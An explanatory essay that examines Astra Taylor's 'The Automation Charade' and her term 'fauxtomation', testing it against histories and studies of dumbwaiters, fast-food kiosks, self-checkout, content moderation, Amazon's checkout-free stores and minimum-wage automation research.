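# Astra Taylor's "The Automation Charade" and the idea of fauxtomation

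## What does "The Automation Charade" argue?

"The Automation Charade" is an essay about technology and work by Astra Taylor, a Canadian-American writer and documentary filmmaker. Logic, a San Francisco magazine of technology criticism, published it on August 1, 2018, in its fifth issue, *Failure*. Taylor argues that much of what companies sell as automation still depends on people, who often work for little or no pay, and that employers use talk of robots against workers who ask for better treatment. She calls this pretended automation "fauxtomation", from the French *faux* ("false").

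Taylor's films include *Examined Life* (2008), a set of conversations with philosophers, and *What Is Democracy?* (2018). In *The People's Platform* (2014), she doubted that the internet had made culture more democratic. She took part in Occupy Wall Street and later co-founded the Debt Collective, a union of debtors that campaigns to cancel debts. The essay is as much a part of that organizing as of her criticism, because she addresses it to the left and ends it with demands.

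### The steps of the argument

Taylor's *The Automation Charade* (2018) opens with a manager who tells an exhausted, badly paid worker that someone else would do the job for less, or that a machine would do it for free. Taylor writes that employers have threatened workers with cheaper workers since market society began. Threatening them with machines also lets managers blame technological progress, so they no longer have to answer for the decision to cut a job or a wage.

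Taylor's main claim is that automation is "both a reality and an ideology". The reality is that machines take over tasks, and the ideology is the belief that most people's work will inevitably stop being needed, which she calls the "myth of human obsolescence". Her chief example is how advocates for business responded to the Fight for 15, the American fast-food workers' campaign for a $15 hourly wage. They said higher pay would only lead employers to replace workers with machines.

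Taylor writes that automated processes are often far less impressive than their publicity, and that sometimes there is no automated process at all. A company may cut jobs and salaries while people continue to work beside or behind the machines, in simpler jobs or without pay. At a McDonald's kiosk, for example, customers enter orders that a cashier used to take. Content moderators check and remove violent or sexual posts, a job that users may credit to an algorithm.

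Finally, when a company calls such an arrangement automation, it leaves out the people who do the work. Taylor argues that this strengthens the impression that unpaid work has no value and gets everyone used to the idea that they will one day be superfluous. The mislabeling therefore supports the myth, because a future without workers looks more plausible when the public credits more work to machines.

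Each of these steps could be true or false independently of the others. A worker can take a threat of replacement seriously whether or not the machine exists, so the claim about ideology doesn't depend on the claim about people behind the machines. A company might also hide its workers only to impress investors, without meaning to frighten anyone. Taylor supports the link between the two claims with interpretation and examples rather than measurement, which is normal for a magazine essay but leaves much for others to test.

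### What the word covers

After the McDonald's example, Taylor proposes "fauxtomation" as a better name for what happens at the kiosk. She distinguishes a harmless form from a harmful one. The harmless form is a marketing ploy that makes a pointless product look advanced. Her example is the Tovala "smart oven", which connects to Wi-Fi and scans a barcode for instructions on reheating ready-made meals sold by subscription. Taylor considers these overpriced TV dinners heated in an expensive toaster. The harmful form teaches people to discount unpaid work and expect to become redundant.

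Later in the essay, Taylor comes closer to a definition when she writes that fauxtomation can be hard to spot because "by definition it aims to disguise the real character of the work". That fits content moderation, where the worker may be in Manila and the user never learns of it. It fits the kiosk less well, because customers can see who is tapping the screen and overlook only that the tapping used to be somebody's job. The oven's owner may overrate it, but Taylor does not point to any concealed worker. The word therefore covers three different things: an exaggerated gadget, a task that a firm has passed to its customers (work transfer), and paid work that the user does not see (hidden work). In each case, the seller presents a process as automatic although people still do the work, but this describes the oven only loosely.

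Taylor also published a shorter version, "The faux-bot revolution", in *A field guide to the future of work*, edited by Benedict Dellot. The RSA, a British charity with a research program on the future of work, published the guide in December 2018. In Logic, Taylor wrote that fauxtomation "can sometimes be hard to discern", but in the shorter version she calls it "purposely hard to discern", which makes intention part of the definition. This makes the term more precise but harder to apply, because an outsider can usually establish that a company relies on human work but can seldom establish why the company doesn't disclose it.

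Taylor first used the word "fauxtomation" in 2017, the year before she argued for it in the essay. A blog post of June 24, 2017, *Fauxtomation* (2017), credits it to her Twitter account, @astradisastra, on June 19. The same post says that by the next day Mel Healy had written an essay connecting the word to the Mechanical Turk, the eighteenth-century chess "automaton" with a human player inside. Healy compared that player to the workers in India and the Philippines who maintain and moderate social media for technology firms. Healy thus took the word to mean a person concealed in a machine, a narrower meaning than Taylor gave it in Logic. Later writers tend to date the coinage to Taylor's 2018 essay, as Pioneer Works' *The New Mechanical Turks* does.

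### Jefferson's dumbwaiters

Wealthy households used devices to keep workers out of sight long before software existed. The best-known American case is Monticello, the Virginia plantation house of Thomas Jefferson, who enslaved more than 600 people over his lifetime and freed only seven. In *The Dumbwaiter in America*, Shirley Dongwei Chen describes three devices there that all came to be called "dumbwaiters". "Dumb" here has its old meaning of mute. One was a small stand of shelves on casters, a kind Jefferson had got used to in Paris, according to Monticello's *Dumbwaiters*. Another was a door that turned on a central pivot and had shelves on one side. The third was a lift for wine.

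To diners at Monticello, dinner seemed to arrive almost by itself, because the many people delivering it worked behind the wall. Monticello's *A Greater Eye to Convenience* describes how the food went from a kitchen under the south terrace, through a covered passage and up a narrow, steep staircase to the back of the revolving door. Enslaved workers loaded the shelves and turned the door, and the dishes appeared in the dining room. The wine came up through the sides of the fireplace. Monticello's *Design and Decor* explains that an enslaved worker in the cellar put a bottle into a box, and either a member of the family or Burwell Colbert, the enslaved butler, pulled it up. Chen notes that somebody had to stand by in the cellar throughout dinner.

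Jefferson wanted his dinner conversations kept private. Margaret Bayard Smith, a frequent guest, wrote that at the small dinners he gave as president, each diner had his own dumbwaiter, so no servant needed to be in the room. She reported that he believed servants who repeated, and misreported, table talk caused much of the discord in private and public life. *Dumbwaiters and Smartphones*, a post on CASTAC's anthropology blog, concludes that the one function all his dumbwaiters shared was to hide labor and service.

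It is less clear whether they also saved labor. Chen says flatly that they did not. Incollect's *New Perspectives on Domestic Life at Monticello* calls them labor-saving because Colbert could run a dinner with only a few waiters. Both accounts can be true, since there may have been fewer people in the dining room while others waited in the cellar and on the stairs. Neither account adds up the hours. The story does support Taylor's point that a device can hide workers without replacing them. It supports her less on disguise. Jefferson's guests could forget the workers for an evening, but they knew that he held people in slavery and must have known that people had cooked the meal.

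### Housework as the model

Taylor draws on socialist feminism to explain why work that people do not see also seems worthless. She values it because it addresses the basic question of what work is. Socialist feminists argue that capitalism depends partly on hiding certain kinds of work, refusing to pay for them, and pretending that they are not work.

Taylor adds that women have heard promises of liberation by machine for about as long as there have been consumer goods. The essay includes a picture from a 1920s Hoover catalog of a woman vacuuming in a mask that measures the carbon dioxide she exhales, to test how much energy the job takes. The catalog advertises the "least fatiguing way" to clean a carpet. Taylor counters such promises with *More Work for Mother*, Ruth Schwartz Cowan's 1983 history of household technology. In Taylor's summary, Cowan found that electric irons and vacuum cleaners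 added to the housewife's daily chores and raised the standard of cleanliness expected of her. Housekeeping also became more solitary, more time-consuming and more firmly women's work.

This is good evidence that a labor-saving device need not save labor. If a machine halves the time it takes to clean a floor, but the household then expects the floor to be cleaned three times as often, the week's work goes up. In Cowan's case, machines such as the vacuum cleaner really do the task, but they fail to reduce work because expectations rise. In Taylor's other examples, such as the kiosk and the moderated feed, people still do work that the machine never took over.

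Taylor draws on Silvia Federici, an Italian theorist who was active in the 1970s in Wages for Housework, a group that demanded pay for domestic work. Federici writes about reproductive labor, the cooking, cleaning and caring that keep people alive and able to work, which women mostly do without pay. Taylor describes a 2017 talk at the University of Toronto where a graduate student asked Federici how automation would swell the "reserve army of labor", Karl Marx's term for people without steady employment. The student assumed that there would soon be too little work to go round and that masses of people would become surplus. Much of the audience nodded, including Taylor. Federici rejected the premise and told the room, "Don't let them make you think that you are disposable."

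Taylor concludes that reproductive labor is the foundation of the real economy, not a supplement to it. Every bridge, factory and app depends on it, and the whole system would collapse without it. Women in the home have been led to believe they matter less than they do, and she writes that this is increasingly true of "the postindustrial precariat at large", meaning the mass of people in insecure jobs.

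That step holds only in part. Federici claims that employers do not recognize housework and that nothing else could run without it. The first claim applies reasonably well to moderators and to shoppers who scan their own groceries, but the second applies much less well. Children need raising and sick people need care in any economy, whatever machines it has, while a platform needs human moderators and a shop needs somebody at the scanner only as long as a machine would do the job worse or at greater cost. And even an employer that needs a group of workers may be able to replace them one at a time, which is the threat the manager makes in Taylor's opening scene.

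Marxist feminists have disagreed about how far to extend the idea. *The Rationalization of Leisure*, an article in the journal Lateral, applies feminist theory about unpaid reproductive work to digital media, much as Taylor does, but resists treating online consumption and leisure as unpaid labor. It looks instead at how firms use technology to profit from unwaged time. On that account, a firm can gain from a customer's time at a screen without the customer being an unpaid employee. Hoang Minh (2026), in *From Machinery to Social Reproduction*, is closer to Taylor, arguing that AI reorganizes and obscures human labor rather than replacing it, and that it draws on the unpaid social conditions that keep workers going.

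### Concessions and demands

Taylor accepts that machines replace people and that new technology puts "a whole new range of jobs at risk". Digital photography and Instagram ruined Kodak. Netflix and Amazon put the video-rental chain Blockbuster out of business, and cash machines made many bank tellers obsolete.

The bank teller is an awkward example for Taylor. At a cash machine, as at a McDonald's kiosk, the customer enters a request that an employee used to take, yet she calls the cash machine automation and the kiosk fauxtomation. The distinction is defensible, because the cash machine also counts and dispenses the money, while the kiosk leaves the cooking and carrying to staff. But the difference is only in how much of the task the machine does, and Taylor gives no rule for how much it must do to count as automation.

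These three cases do not appear in the RSA version, where Taylor writes instead that "work rarely disappears". In his foreword, Dellot goes further and summarizes her as saying that automation is "mostly a charade". The argument presented there is bolder than the one in Logic and harder to defend. In the same collection, the writer Calum Chace points out that farming employed 80 percent of American workers in 1800 and employs about 1 percent now. Work did disappear from the fields, but, as Chace says, the farmhands' grandchildren found other jobs, which partly supports Taylor's view that people do not simply become useless. Chace doubts that it will go so well next time, because the coming machines will compete for mental work too.

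Taylor objects to treating such losses as inevitable. Saying "robots are taking our jobs" gives technology an agency that it does not, or does not yet, have. She would rather say that capitalists invest in robots to weaken and replace workers and grow richer, which she admits is less catchy but considers more accurate. The rewording matters to her because people can contest an investment decision but not a law of nature.

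Taylor therefore argues that the left should answer people who speak of automation as the next stage of production by demanding a federal job guarantee, which would offer meaningful work to everyone who wants it, or a much shorter workweek that shares out the existing jobs. It should answer those who predict mass unemployment by demanding collective ownership of the robots, generous benefits that do not depend on having a job, and a progressive form of universal basic income. The slogan for these demands is "Wages for All Work", an update of the 1970s slogan.

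The proposals on this list do not depend on Taylor being right about automation. If robots replace workers, the robots' owners would share the proceeds, and if they don't, people would still have shorter hours or a guaranteed job. But the proposals rest on different principles. A basic income goes to people whatever they do, while a wage for all work pays them for working, so someone would have to decide what counts as work, a question Taylor leaves open. In the RSA version, she writes that automation can help bring prosperity and leisure to everyone, but only once changes of this kind are in place.

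## Who does the work when a machine is said to do it?

Taylor claims that much supposed automation moves work to someone else or hides it. The simplest way to check this is to follow one task and see who performs it, as she does with a promotional video for McDonald's touchscreen kiosks.

### One order at McDonald's

Writing about the video for Forbes, Ed Rensi, a former chief executive of McDonald's, found it "striking" that employees who would once have run a cash register now only monitored a customer's choices on a screen. Taylor replies in *The Automation Charade* that the scene is striking for how un-automated it looks. Customers enter their own orders for free, while young employees hover nearby and bring meals to the tables. It reminds her less of science fiction than of the midcentury automat, a restaurant where customers took ready-made dishes from behind small glass doors.

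An order has five steps, and the kiosk does not affect them all equally.

| Step | With a cashier | With a kiosk |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Customer, unpaid | Customer, unpaid, with extras suggested on the screen |
| Entering the order | Cashier, paid | Customer, unpaid |
| Paying | Customer, unpaid, and cashier, paid | Customer, unpaid, and the machine |
| Cooking | Kitchen staff, paid | Kitchen staff, paid |
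| Serving | Counter staff, paid | Staff who bring the meal to the table, paid |

Taylor is right that the kiosk shifts the work of entering an order from an employee to a customer, but it may also eliminate some work. At the counter, the customer says the order and the cashier types it, while the kiosk takes up only the customer's time. If customers are about as quick at the screen as at the counter, ordering takes less human work in total, so the kiosk does automate a little.

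Some customers take longer to order and pay at a kiosk than to tell a cashier they want a burger and fries, according to Meyersohn's (2024) report for CNN, *McDonald’s touchscreen kiosks were feared as job killers. Instead, something surprising happened*. He also found that kiosks had given kitchen staff extra work, because people order more food at a screen. The head of the burger chain Shake Shack told investors that a kiosk always suggests the milkshake or the fries, whereas an employee facing a line of 40 people may not. McDonald's was moving cashiers to other jobs, including "guest experience lead", who helps customers use the kiosks. RJ Hottovy, a restaurant analyst, told Meyersohn that kiosks should save labor in theory, but that restaurants often use the saved labor for mobile orders and deliveries.

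Kiosks do not always lead to larger orders either. Meyersohn cites Temple University researchers who found that kiosk customers feel more stress and buy less when there is a line behind them.

Meyersohn's figures on jobs are weaker evidence. Fast-food and similar restaurants employed nearly 150,000 more people than before the pandemic, a rise of 3 percent. Employment did not collapse, but it might have grown faster without kiosks, and the total includes chains such as Subway and Starbucks that hardly use them. Gonzalez (2025), in *The Seamless Customer Experience*, a University of Chicago thesis on fast food, cites a more useful study of restaurants that adopted the machines. In that 2023 study, the economist Chungeun Yoon found that restaurants with self-service technology kept the same number of staff but paid part-time employees less, while the relative wages of skilled workers rose. The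 study covers only the short term, but if it is right, kiosks can lower some workers' pay without eliminating their jobs.

### Workers who like the screens

Gonzalez agrees with Taylor that kiosks rarely replace anyone, but disagrees about what it is like to work behind them. Taylor treats it as a loss when customers no longer see the people who serve them. Gonzalez held a similar view until a friend told him about a McDonald's employee who loved the new system because he could put in headphones and wrap burgers without interruption. Gonzalez then read workers' online forums and interviewed some workers. Eva, who had a summer job at an acai bowl restaurant, said that when it was quiet her managers pointed customers to the kiosks to avoid taking their orders.

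Kiosks and digital orders made the job less pleasant for other workers. One McDonald's employee wrote on a forum that customers got very angry about the kiosks and that nobody wanted to be stationed beside them. Diego, a Starbucks barista, could face fifty or sixty digital orders at peak times, while people who had ordered in person grew impatient and blamed the staff. Nacho, who worked at a McDonald's, liked the register best because he enjoyed talking to people. Gonzalez concludes that these systems are neither simply good nor simply bad for workers.

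A few interviews and forum posts can show that some workers are glad to be left alone by customers, but not how common that view is. This evidence corrects Taylor on one point but doesn't address her complaint about pay, since someone can enjoy a quieter shift and still earn less for it.

### What self-checkout changes for cashiers

Self-checkout is a much larger example of the same transfer of work. Moradi, Levy and Cheyre (2025), all at Cornell University, call self-service machines "pseudo-automation" because the machines mostly shift tasks to unpaid customers. Their paper, *Pseudo-Automation*, reports that the share of American supermarkets with self-checkout rose from 6 percent in 1999 to 38 percent in 2003. By a more recent industry measure, 96 percent of grocery stores have it, and it handles 29 percent of grocery transactions.

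Shops were moving work to customers long before they had computers. In the nineteenth century, a shopper typically gave a clerk a list, and the clerk measured and packed the goods. Clarence Saunders opened the first Piggly Wiggly in 1916 and let customers take packaged goods from the shelves themselves. Few shoppers today would consider this unpaid work for the store. People decide which tasks are an employee's job partly by what they are used to. In time, scanning their own groceries may seem as ordinary to them as pushing a cart.

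Moradi and colleagues interviewed 22 current and former cashiers in 15 states to find out what happens to the employees who remain. They recruited the first ten through a workers' rights organization and a Reddit forum called "retailhell". People found that way might be unusually hostile to self-checkout or management, so the researchers recruited another twelve through a Facebook advertisement. The two groups gave similar answers.

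The cashiers described three changes. A self-checkout attendant has to watch several customers at once instead of serving one at a time. Most of the attendant's work is handling problems, such as mis-scanned items, age checks and suspected thefts. Ordinary lanes also become more tiring, because customers with only a few items use self-checkout and leave the biggest baskets to the cashiers.

These changes also set employees against customers. One cashier was helping a customer who had rung up organic lemons instead of regular ones, and asked about two unscanned items in the customer's bag. The customer swore at her. To avoid such scenes, some cashiers blame the machine, even when its alert may be correct. Others approach a suspected thief with so many offers of help that the person gives up, a method one worker called "customer servicing them to death". Moradi and colleagues cite a survey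 by Eom and Schneider in which retail workers reported more rudeness from customers at stores with self-checkout than at stores without it.

Some of the cashiers preferred self-checkout because they could stand back until something went wrong or because the pace varied. Others found the quiet spells boring.

The study therefore supports Taylor's view that people still work alongside the machine, and adds that some of this work is new. But the researchers spoke almost entirely to people who still worked as cashiers. They acknowledge that their sample was unlikely to include anyone a store had let go, so the interviews provide little evidence of how many jobs disappeared.

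### How a shop saves wages when the work remains

Suppose a cashier scans a basket in two minutes while the shopper waits. That takes four minutes of human time, two of them paid. Now suppose the shopper takes four minutes to scan the same basket at a self-checkout, and one attendant watches six machines, so the attendant's share is 40 seconds. The total rises to four minutes and 40 seconds, but the paid time falls by two-thirds. These invented figures show how a shop can save money with a less efficient process when customers do most of the work for free.

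The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that reduce the demand for workers without making production much better. Moradi and colleagues apply the term to self-checkout. A highly productive machine also displaces workers, but it can create other jobs by making goods so much cheaper that people buy more of them or have money left to spend elsewhere. A so-so machine saves the employer just enough to be worth installing, so there is little extra spending to make up for the lost work.

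Paid work can be lost even if, as Taylor remarks, work has not disappeared from the restaurant floor. Moradi and colleagues interviewed the manager of a small convenience store on a military base who had asked to replace a retired employee. The company installed a self-checkout machine instead, and the general manager joked, "Here's your third employee." The store had one fewer job, although nobody was laid off. But at a health-food store, a manager said the company had cut the budget for checkout staff without reducing anybody's hours, because the store had never found enough people to use the full budget.

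This may explain why people disagree about self-checkout and employment. Meyersohn writes that it has not caused retail job losses. Megan Cotter, a Rhode Island state representative, says that companies use it specifically to employ fewer people for fewer hours. A company can do what Cotter describes without laying anyone off, by leaving vacancies unfilled. Neither gives figures that isolate the effect of the machines.

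### Lawmakers step in

Moradi and colleagues note that Target, Walmart and Dollar General had cut back on self-checkout by the time of their study, often citing theft and other losses. Since then, several American governments have regulated self-checkout.

Long Beach, California, was the first to regulate self-checkout staffing. According to the law firm Seyfarth (2025), an ordinance in force since September 2025 requires grocery stores and drugstores to have one employee supervising every three self-checkout stations, in order to improve safety and reduce theft. LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet, reported that at least four Albertsons-owned stores in the area responded by closing their self-checkout lanes.

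Almost a year later, the city surveyed managers and company representatives from 13 affected stores. Donegan (2026), in *Monday Morning Coffee*, reports that ten of the stores had closed their self-checkout lanes and the other three had restricted them. The retailers said the rules were confusing and customers faced longer lines. Labor groups said their members had lighter workloads and the stores were safer.

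Many of these stores apparently found self-checkout worthwhile only with fewer employees than the law demands, as one would expect if the savings came mainly from wages. But a store might have closed its self-checkout lanes because the ordinance also limits customers there to 15 items, bans some locked-up goods from the machines, or allows people to sue over violations. The retailers also had an interest in making the law look burdensome.

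The California cities of Costa Mesa and Santa Ana have followed with nearly identical ordinances, which took effect in April and June 2026, according to *From Long Beach to Providence* (Rosenquist and Stilley, 2026), an overview from a law firm that represents employers. Costa Mesa's council will review the effects in 2027, according to the city's *Self-Checkout Ordinance* page. In October 2026, a San Francisco supervisor proposed requiring one human cashier for every three kiosks (Hughes, 2026, *SF supe proposes ordinance to tie number of self-checkouts*).

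Rhode Island passed the first statewide self-checkout law in June 2026, effective January 2027. It requires one staffed checkout for every three self-checkouts in operation, except before 8 a.m., after 8 p.m. and in emergencies, according to the Rhode Island Legislature's *President Lawson, Rep. Cotter bill to establish limits on grocery self-checkouts signed* (2026). Employees may not have other duties while monitoring the machines. Long Beach's one-to-three ratio counts employees who supervise customers at the machines, while Rhode Island's counts staffed checkouts, where a cashier does the scanning. Rep. Cotter called the law "a jobs issue", which is closer to Taylor's concern than Long Beach's stated aim of reducing theft.

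### The people behind a clean feed

Unlike shoppers at a self-checkout, who know they are scanning the groceries themselves, Facebook users can't see why their feeds contain no beheadings. In *The Automation Charade*, Taylor draws on *The Moderators*, a 2017 documentary by Adrian Chen and Ciarán Cassidy about people who screen online posts. She writes that hundreds of thousands of people do this work, looking at rape, animal torture and other scarring images so that users don't have to. Many live in the Philippines or India, where wages are lower. She cites Chen's claim that more people moderate content than Facebook or Google officially employs.

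The word "officially" matters in that comparison because outsourced moderators do not count among a platform's own employees. Outsourced moderation is Taylor's best example of hidden work, since it can make a platform look like a company that runs mostly on software.

Taylor goes too far when she says that human beings, and *not* algorithms, keep social media feeds clean. Software can catch some posts while people judge the rest. The researchers Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri use the term "ghost work" for this kind of arrangement, in which low-paid people label training data, deal with unusual cases and correct an algorithm's mistakes. The algorithm does real work in such a system, but users can still badly underestimate how many people the system needs.

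Moderation also differs from the kiosk in that the technology created new jobs, though often bad ones. The kiosk passed part of the work of McDonald's order-takers to customers. Social media companies had no earlier workforce of this size checking the public's photographs and videos, and came to need one as they grew.

### Amazon's shops without checkouts

Amazon's Just Walk Out comes closer to removing the cashier's task. Cameras and sensors follow shoppers through the store and register what they take, and the system charges them after they leave. Neither employees nor customers scan anything at a till.

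In May 2023, The Information, a technology news site, reported that human reviewers in India helped run Amazon's cashier-free checkout system. The story spread widely only in April 2024, by which time many people had come to believe that the reviewers simply watched shoppers and rang up their purchases. The Information complained that others had distorted its reporting. Moradi and colleagues give a common version of the story, in which a team of about 1,000 people had to review roughly 70 percent of transactions in 2022. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, instead reports that in mid-2022 the system needed about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales, against a target of 20 to 50. The two versions agree only if no sale needed more than one review; if some needed several, people checked fewer than 70 percent of sales.

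Amazon called the reports "erroneous", as quoted in Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Amazon hits back at media reports that its Just Walk Out technology*, and denied that the system relied on reviewers watching remotely. It said its workers labeled real and computer-generated shopping data to improve the system, as is done for most AI systems.

Both sides accept that people in India looked at shopping data, but they disagree about whether those people were training the system or working out the bills of customers who had just left. According to the DeepLearning.AI item, workers did both, labeling video for training and reviewing cases where the system failed. The difference matters for Taylor's argument because training work may shrink as the software improves, whereas a shop that needs a person to check most of its bills has largely moved its cashiers' work to another country.

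The system clearly depended on people at 700 reviews per 1,000 sales, but it would have been largely automatic at Amazon's target. The figure describes one moment in the development of a product that Amazon was still trying to improve, although the item also says that progress was slower than the company expected. A review may also take less time than scanning a full basket, so 700 reviews are not necessarily as much work as serving 700 customers. Amazon says in a later promotional post that Just Walk Out lets shops stay open at night with no staff present, but even if that is true, it does not show how many people check the video elsewhere.

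### When the pretense is the product

Some demonstrations of automation rely on human work that undermines what they are meant to show. At a Tesla event in October 2024, humanoid robots called Optimus served cocktails and mingled with the guests. In *AI's AURA*, Vora and Atanasoski (2026) treat the evening as a performance of an old industrial dream of automated labor. Within days, news reports revealed that people had been helping to control the robots remotely. Such a demonstration does little harm, but guests who took the robots to be autonomous would have overestimated how close such machines were to replacing a waiter.

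In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. The indictment alleges that he raised more than $40 million by claiming that Nate used AI to complete customers' online purchases, when workers in the Philippines placed the orders by hand and the true rate of automation was effectively zero. If the allegations are true, Nate fits Taylor's term "fauxtomation" better than any kiosk does, although its claims were meant to impress investors rather than workers worried about their jobs.

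## Does the fear of robots discipline workers?

Taylor's other main claim in *The Automation Charade* is that employers use the prospect of automation to make workers accept less. For her to be right, someone has to make the threat, and workers have to ask for less or get less because of it. The threat doesn't have to be true.

### The robot in the Wall Street Journal

Taylor's main example is the Fight for 15. On August 29, 2013, fast-food workers went on strike in dozens of American cities, asking for about twice the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. That day, the Employment Policies Institute, a think tank partly funded by the restaurant industry, ran a full-page advertisement in the Wall Street Journal with a picture of a robot making pancakes and a warning that robots could soon replace fast-food workers who demanded a higher minimum wage. In the text, which Taylor quotes, the institute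 called the strikes "a battle against technology", arguing that restaurants facing a $15 wage would have to spend less on service to keep their prices low.

In Marketplace's *Fast food strike* (2013), a report from the day of the strike, Michael Saltsman, the institute's research director, defended the advertisement. He said that the robot, which a Japanese company was developing, was not a stunt, and he projected that employment could fall by up to 27 percent. Dean Baker, an economist at a think tank partly financed by unions, agreed that doubling pay overnight would cost many jobs, but pointed out that the remaining workers would take home twice as much. He added that robots would probably take many of these jobs eventually, so the remaining jobs might as well pay better.

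In May 2016, Ed Rensi, the former McDonald's executive, said that a $35,000 robotic arm was cheaper than an inefficient employee bagging French fries for $15 an hour, according to Time's *Ex-McDonald's CEO* (2016). Fox Business' *$35K Robots Cheaper Than Hiring at $15 Per Hour* quotes the same interview at more length. In it, Rensi said that machines were coming "whether you like it or not" and warned that pushing for higher pay would bring them sooner. He also wanted separate wages for high-school students and entry-level workers.

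By Rensi's figures, a restaurant would want the robotic arm whether it paid workers $15 or $7.25 an hour, so workers could not save their jobs by asking for less. A full-time job at $15 an hour costs about $31,000 a year in wages. Leaving aside maintenance, an arm that fully replaced the worker would pay for itself in a little over a year at that wage, and in under two and a half years at $7.25.

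Business advocates therefore did make the threat publicly. But the institute did not employ the strikers, and by then neither did Rensi. Taylor writes that the institute was "presumably" trying to persuade food-service workers that they were lucky to have a job, but the Wall Street Journal is an odd place to reach them. The advertisement was probably meant for the newspaper's readers, who are more likely to own restaurants or influence wage laws. McDonald's told the magazine Slate in October 2013 that it had no plans to cut labor costs with touch screens, according to OnLabor, a blog about labor and employment law. Managers may well say what the manager in Taylor's opening scene says, but this episode does not include an example of a manager doing so.

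### Would the machines have come anyway?

The warning was that if pay rose, restaurants would install machines they would otherwise have bought later or not at all. Some people with no stake in the restaurant business believed it. Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor writing on the same blog soon after the strike, thought robots would inevitably take over fast-food jobs, probably soon. He was unsure what workers and their leaders planned to do about it.

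The best direct test is a study of McDonald's, the company at the center of the argument. In *Minimum Wages, Wages, and Price Pass-Through*, Ashenfelter and Jurajda (2022) used wages and prices from almost all McDonald's restaurants in the United States from 2016 to 2020, when many states and cities raised their minimum wages. They found that higher minimum wages were not associated with faster adoption of touch-screen ordering.

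Ashenfelter and Jurajda's working paper *Wages, Minimum Wages, and Price Pass-Through* (2021) describes how interviewers phoned the restaurants every year to ask what entry-level crew earned and what a Big Mac cost. They reached 80 percent of the restaurants in 2016 and 71 percent in 2020. From 2017 they also asked about touch screens, which 20 percent of restaurants had that year and 73 percent had by 2020. The economists then checked whether restaurants where the local minimum wage rose were more likely to install the screens than restaurants where it did not.

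Restaurants with rising minimum wages were, if anything, slightly slower to install the screens. Because four years may be too short to capture an investment decision, Ashenfelter and Jurajda also compared 2010, when they assume no restaurant had the screens, with 2020. Over that decade, the difference in adoption associated with minimum wage increases was almost exactly zero. The margin of error makes it unlikely that a 10 percent increase in the minimum wage raised adoption by even one percentage point.

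The restaurants charged more. A 10 percent increase in the minimum wage raised the price of a Big Mac by about 1.4 percent, or 7 cents on a five-dollar burger, which covered most or all of the extra labor cost. In its advertisement, the institute had assumed that restaurants could not raise prices to cover that cost.

However, comparing places would miss the effect of wages if McDonald's expected them to rise across much of the country and responded by installing kiosks everywhere, in low-wage and high-wage areas alike. Ashenfelter and Jurajda's result shows that a restaurant's workers could not have kept the kiosks out by forgoing a raise in their own city, but wages may still have played a part in the company's national plan. The study also did not measure employment.

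The warning looks better founded over a longer period and across the whole economy. In *People versus machines*, Lordan and Neumark (2018) studied American workers from 1980 to 2015 who had no more than a high-school education. They counted a job as automatable if it ranked in the top third for routine tasks, meaning repeated sequences of actions that a programmer could write down. When the minimum wage rose by 10 percent, the share of these workers in automatable jobs fell by about 1 percent, for example from 30 percent to 29.7 percent. The fall was almost twice as large in manufacturing, where older workers were hit hardest. People in automatable jobs also became more likely to be out of work in the following period.

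Lordan and Neumark measured which jobs shrank, not which machines employers bought, so machines may not have taken over all of that work. They mention related research on firms shifting work to customers. When low-skilled labor becomes expensive and a task is hard to automate, a firm may have customers do it instead, as at a self-service gas station. If so, higher pay can encourage what Taylor calls fauxtomation, and the restaurants' warning would be partly true even though no robot takes the job.

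California provided a much larger test in April 2024, when it raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20. Economists still disagree about the result. Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, estimate that after two years the state had about 3.5 percent fewer jobs in limited-service restaurants than it would have had otherwise. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, finds that the law raised fast-food wages by about 7 percent and that far fewer workers left their jobs. He estimates that the law reduced jobs by only about 0.3 percent when he compares California with a mix of places that had followed the same path before the law, and by about 1.3 percent with a more conventional comparison. Even the highest of these estimates is far below Saltsman's 27 percent, though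 he had a much larger raise in mind.

These estimates cover job losses from any cause. For evidence on automation specifically, opponents of the law rely on a study by Stephen Owen, an economics lecturer at UC Santa Cruz, and a team of undergraduates. They interviewed owners and managers at more than 100 restaurants and reviewed financial and hiring records, according to The Washington Times (2026). A commentary in CalMatters (2026) lists order kiosks, mobile apps and AI drive-through ordering among the kinds of automation the study discusses. Michael Reich, an economist at UC Berkeley, complained in Stocktonia (2026) that the team had not checked the owners' and managers' "motivated responses" by interviewing workers. He also objected that the study lacked quantitative evidence, according to Fortune (2026).

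Reich has a point. An owner who says the $20 wage made him buy a kiosk may be describing his decision accurately, but he is also repeating the warning his industry has used against higher wages since 2013. Other industry evidence is weaker. Stocktonia describes an industry-funded report that blamed the wage law for 10,700 lost jobs but started counting almost ten months before the law took effect.

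### What frightened workers do

Economists have modeled how a robot could hold down wages without being installed. In Leduc and Liu's *Robots or Workers?*, an early version of their model, a firm with an open job can either hire a person or adopt a robot. An applicant who asks for too much pay makes the robot more attractive. When business is good, workers would normally win raises, but adopting a robot also becomes more attractive, so wages rise less than they otherwise would. In the published version, Leduc and Liu (2024) argue that this helps explain why employment swings so much more than pay. But the robots in the model can do the work, so it only shows how a credible threat lowers wages. Taylor's argument also requires workers to believe the threat when the robots can't do the work.

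Evidence from wages is suggestive but not conclusive. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, used American survey data and an index of how easily machines could do each job. He concluded that the threat of automation lowers wages even when employers don't adopt the machines, and more so where unions are stronger. Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, found that an additional worker at German manufacturers earned, on average, 79 cents for every euro that worker added to the firm's revenue. In parts of East Germany with weaker unions, greater exposure to industrial robots increased employers' power over workers in routine jobs.

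The two papers have opposite findings on unions. Unionized Americans may have had more pay to lose, while weak German unions had less power to resist. Neither paper documents a manager making a threat, and the effect of fearing robots is hard to separate from the effect of robots already in use nearby. An easily automated job may also pay less because demand for it is falling. These results are consistent with Taylor's account but don't confirm it.

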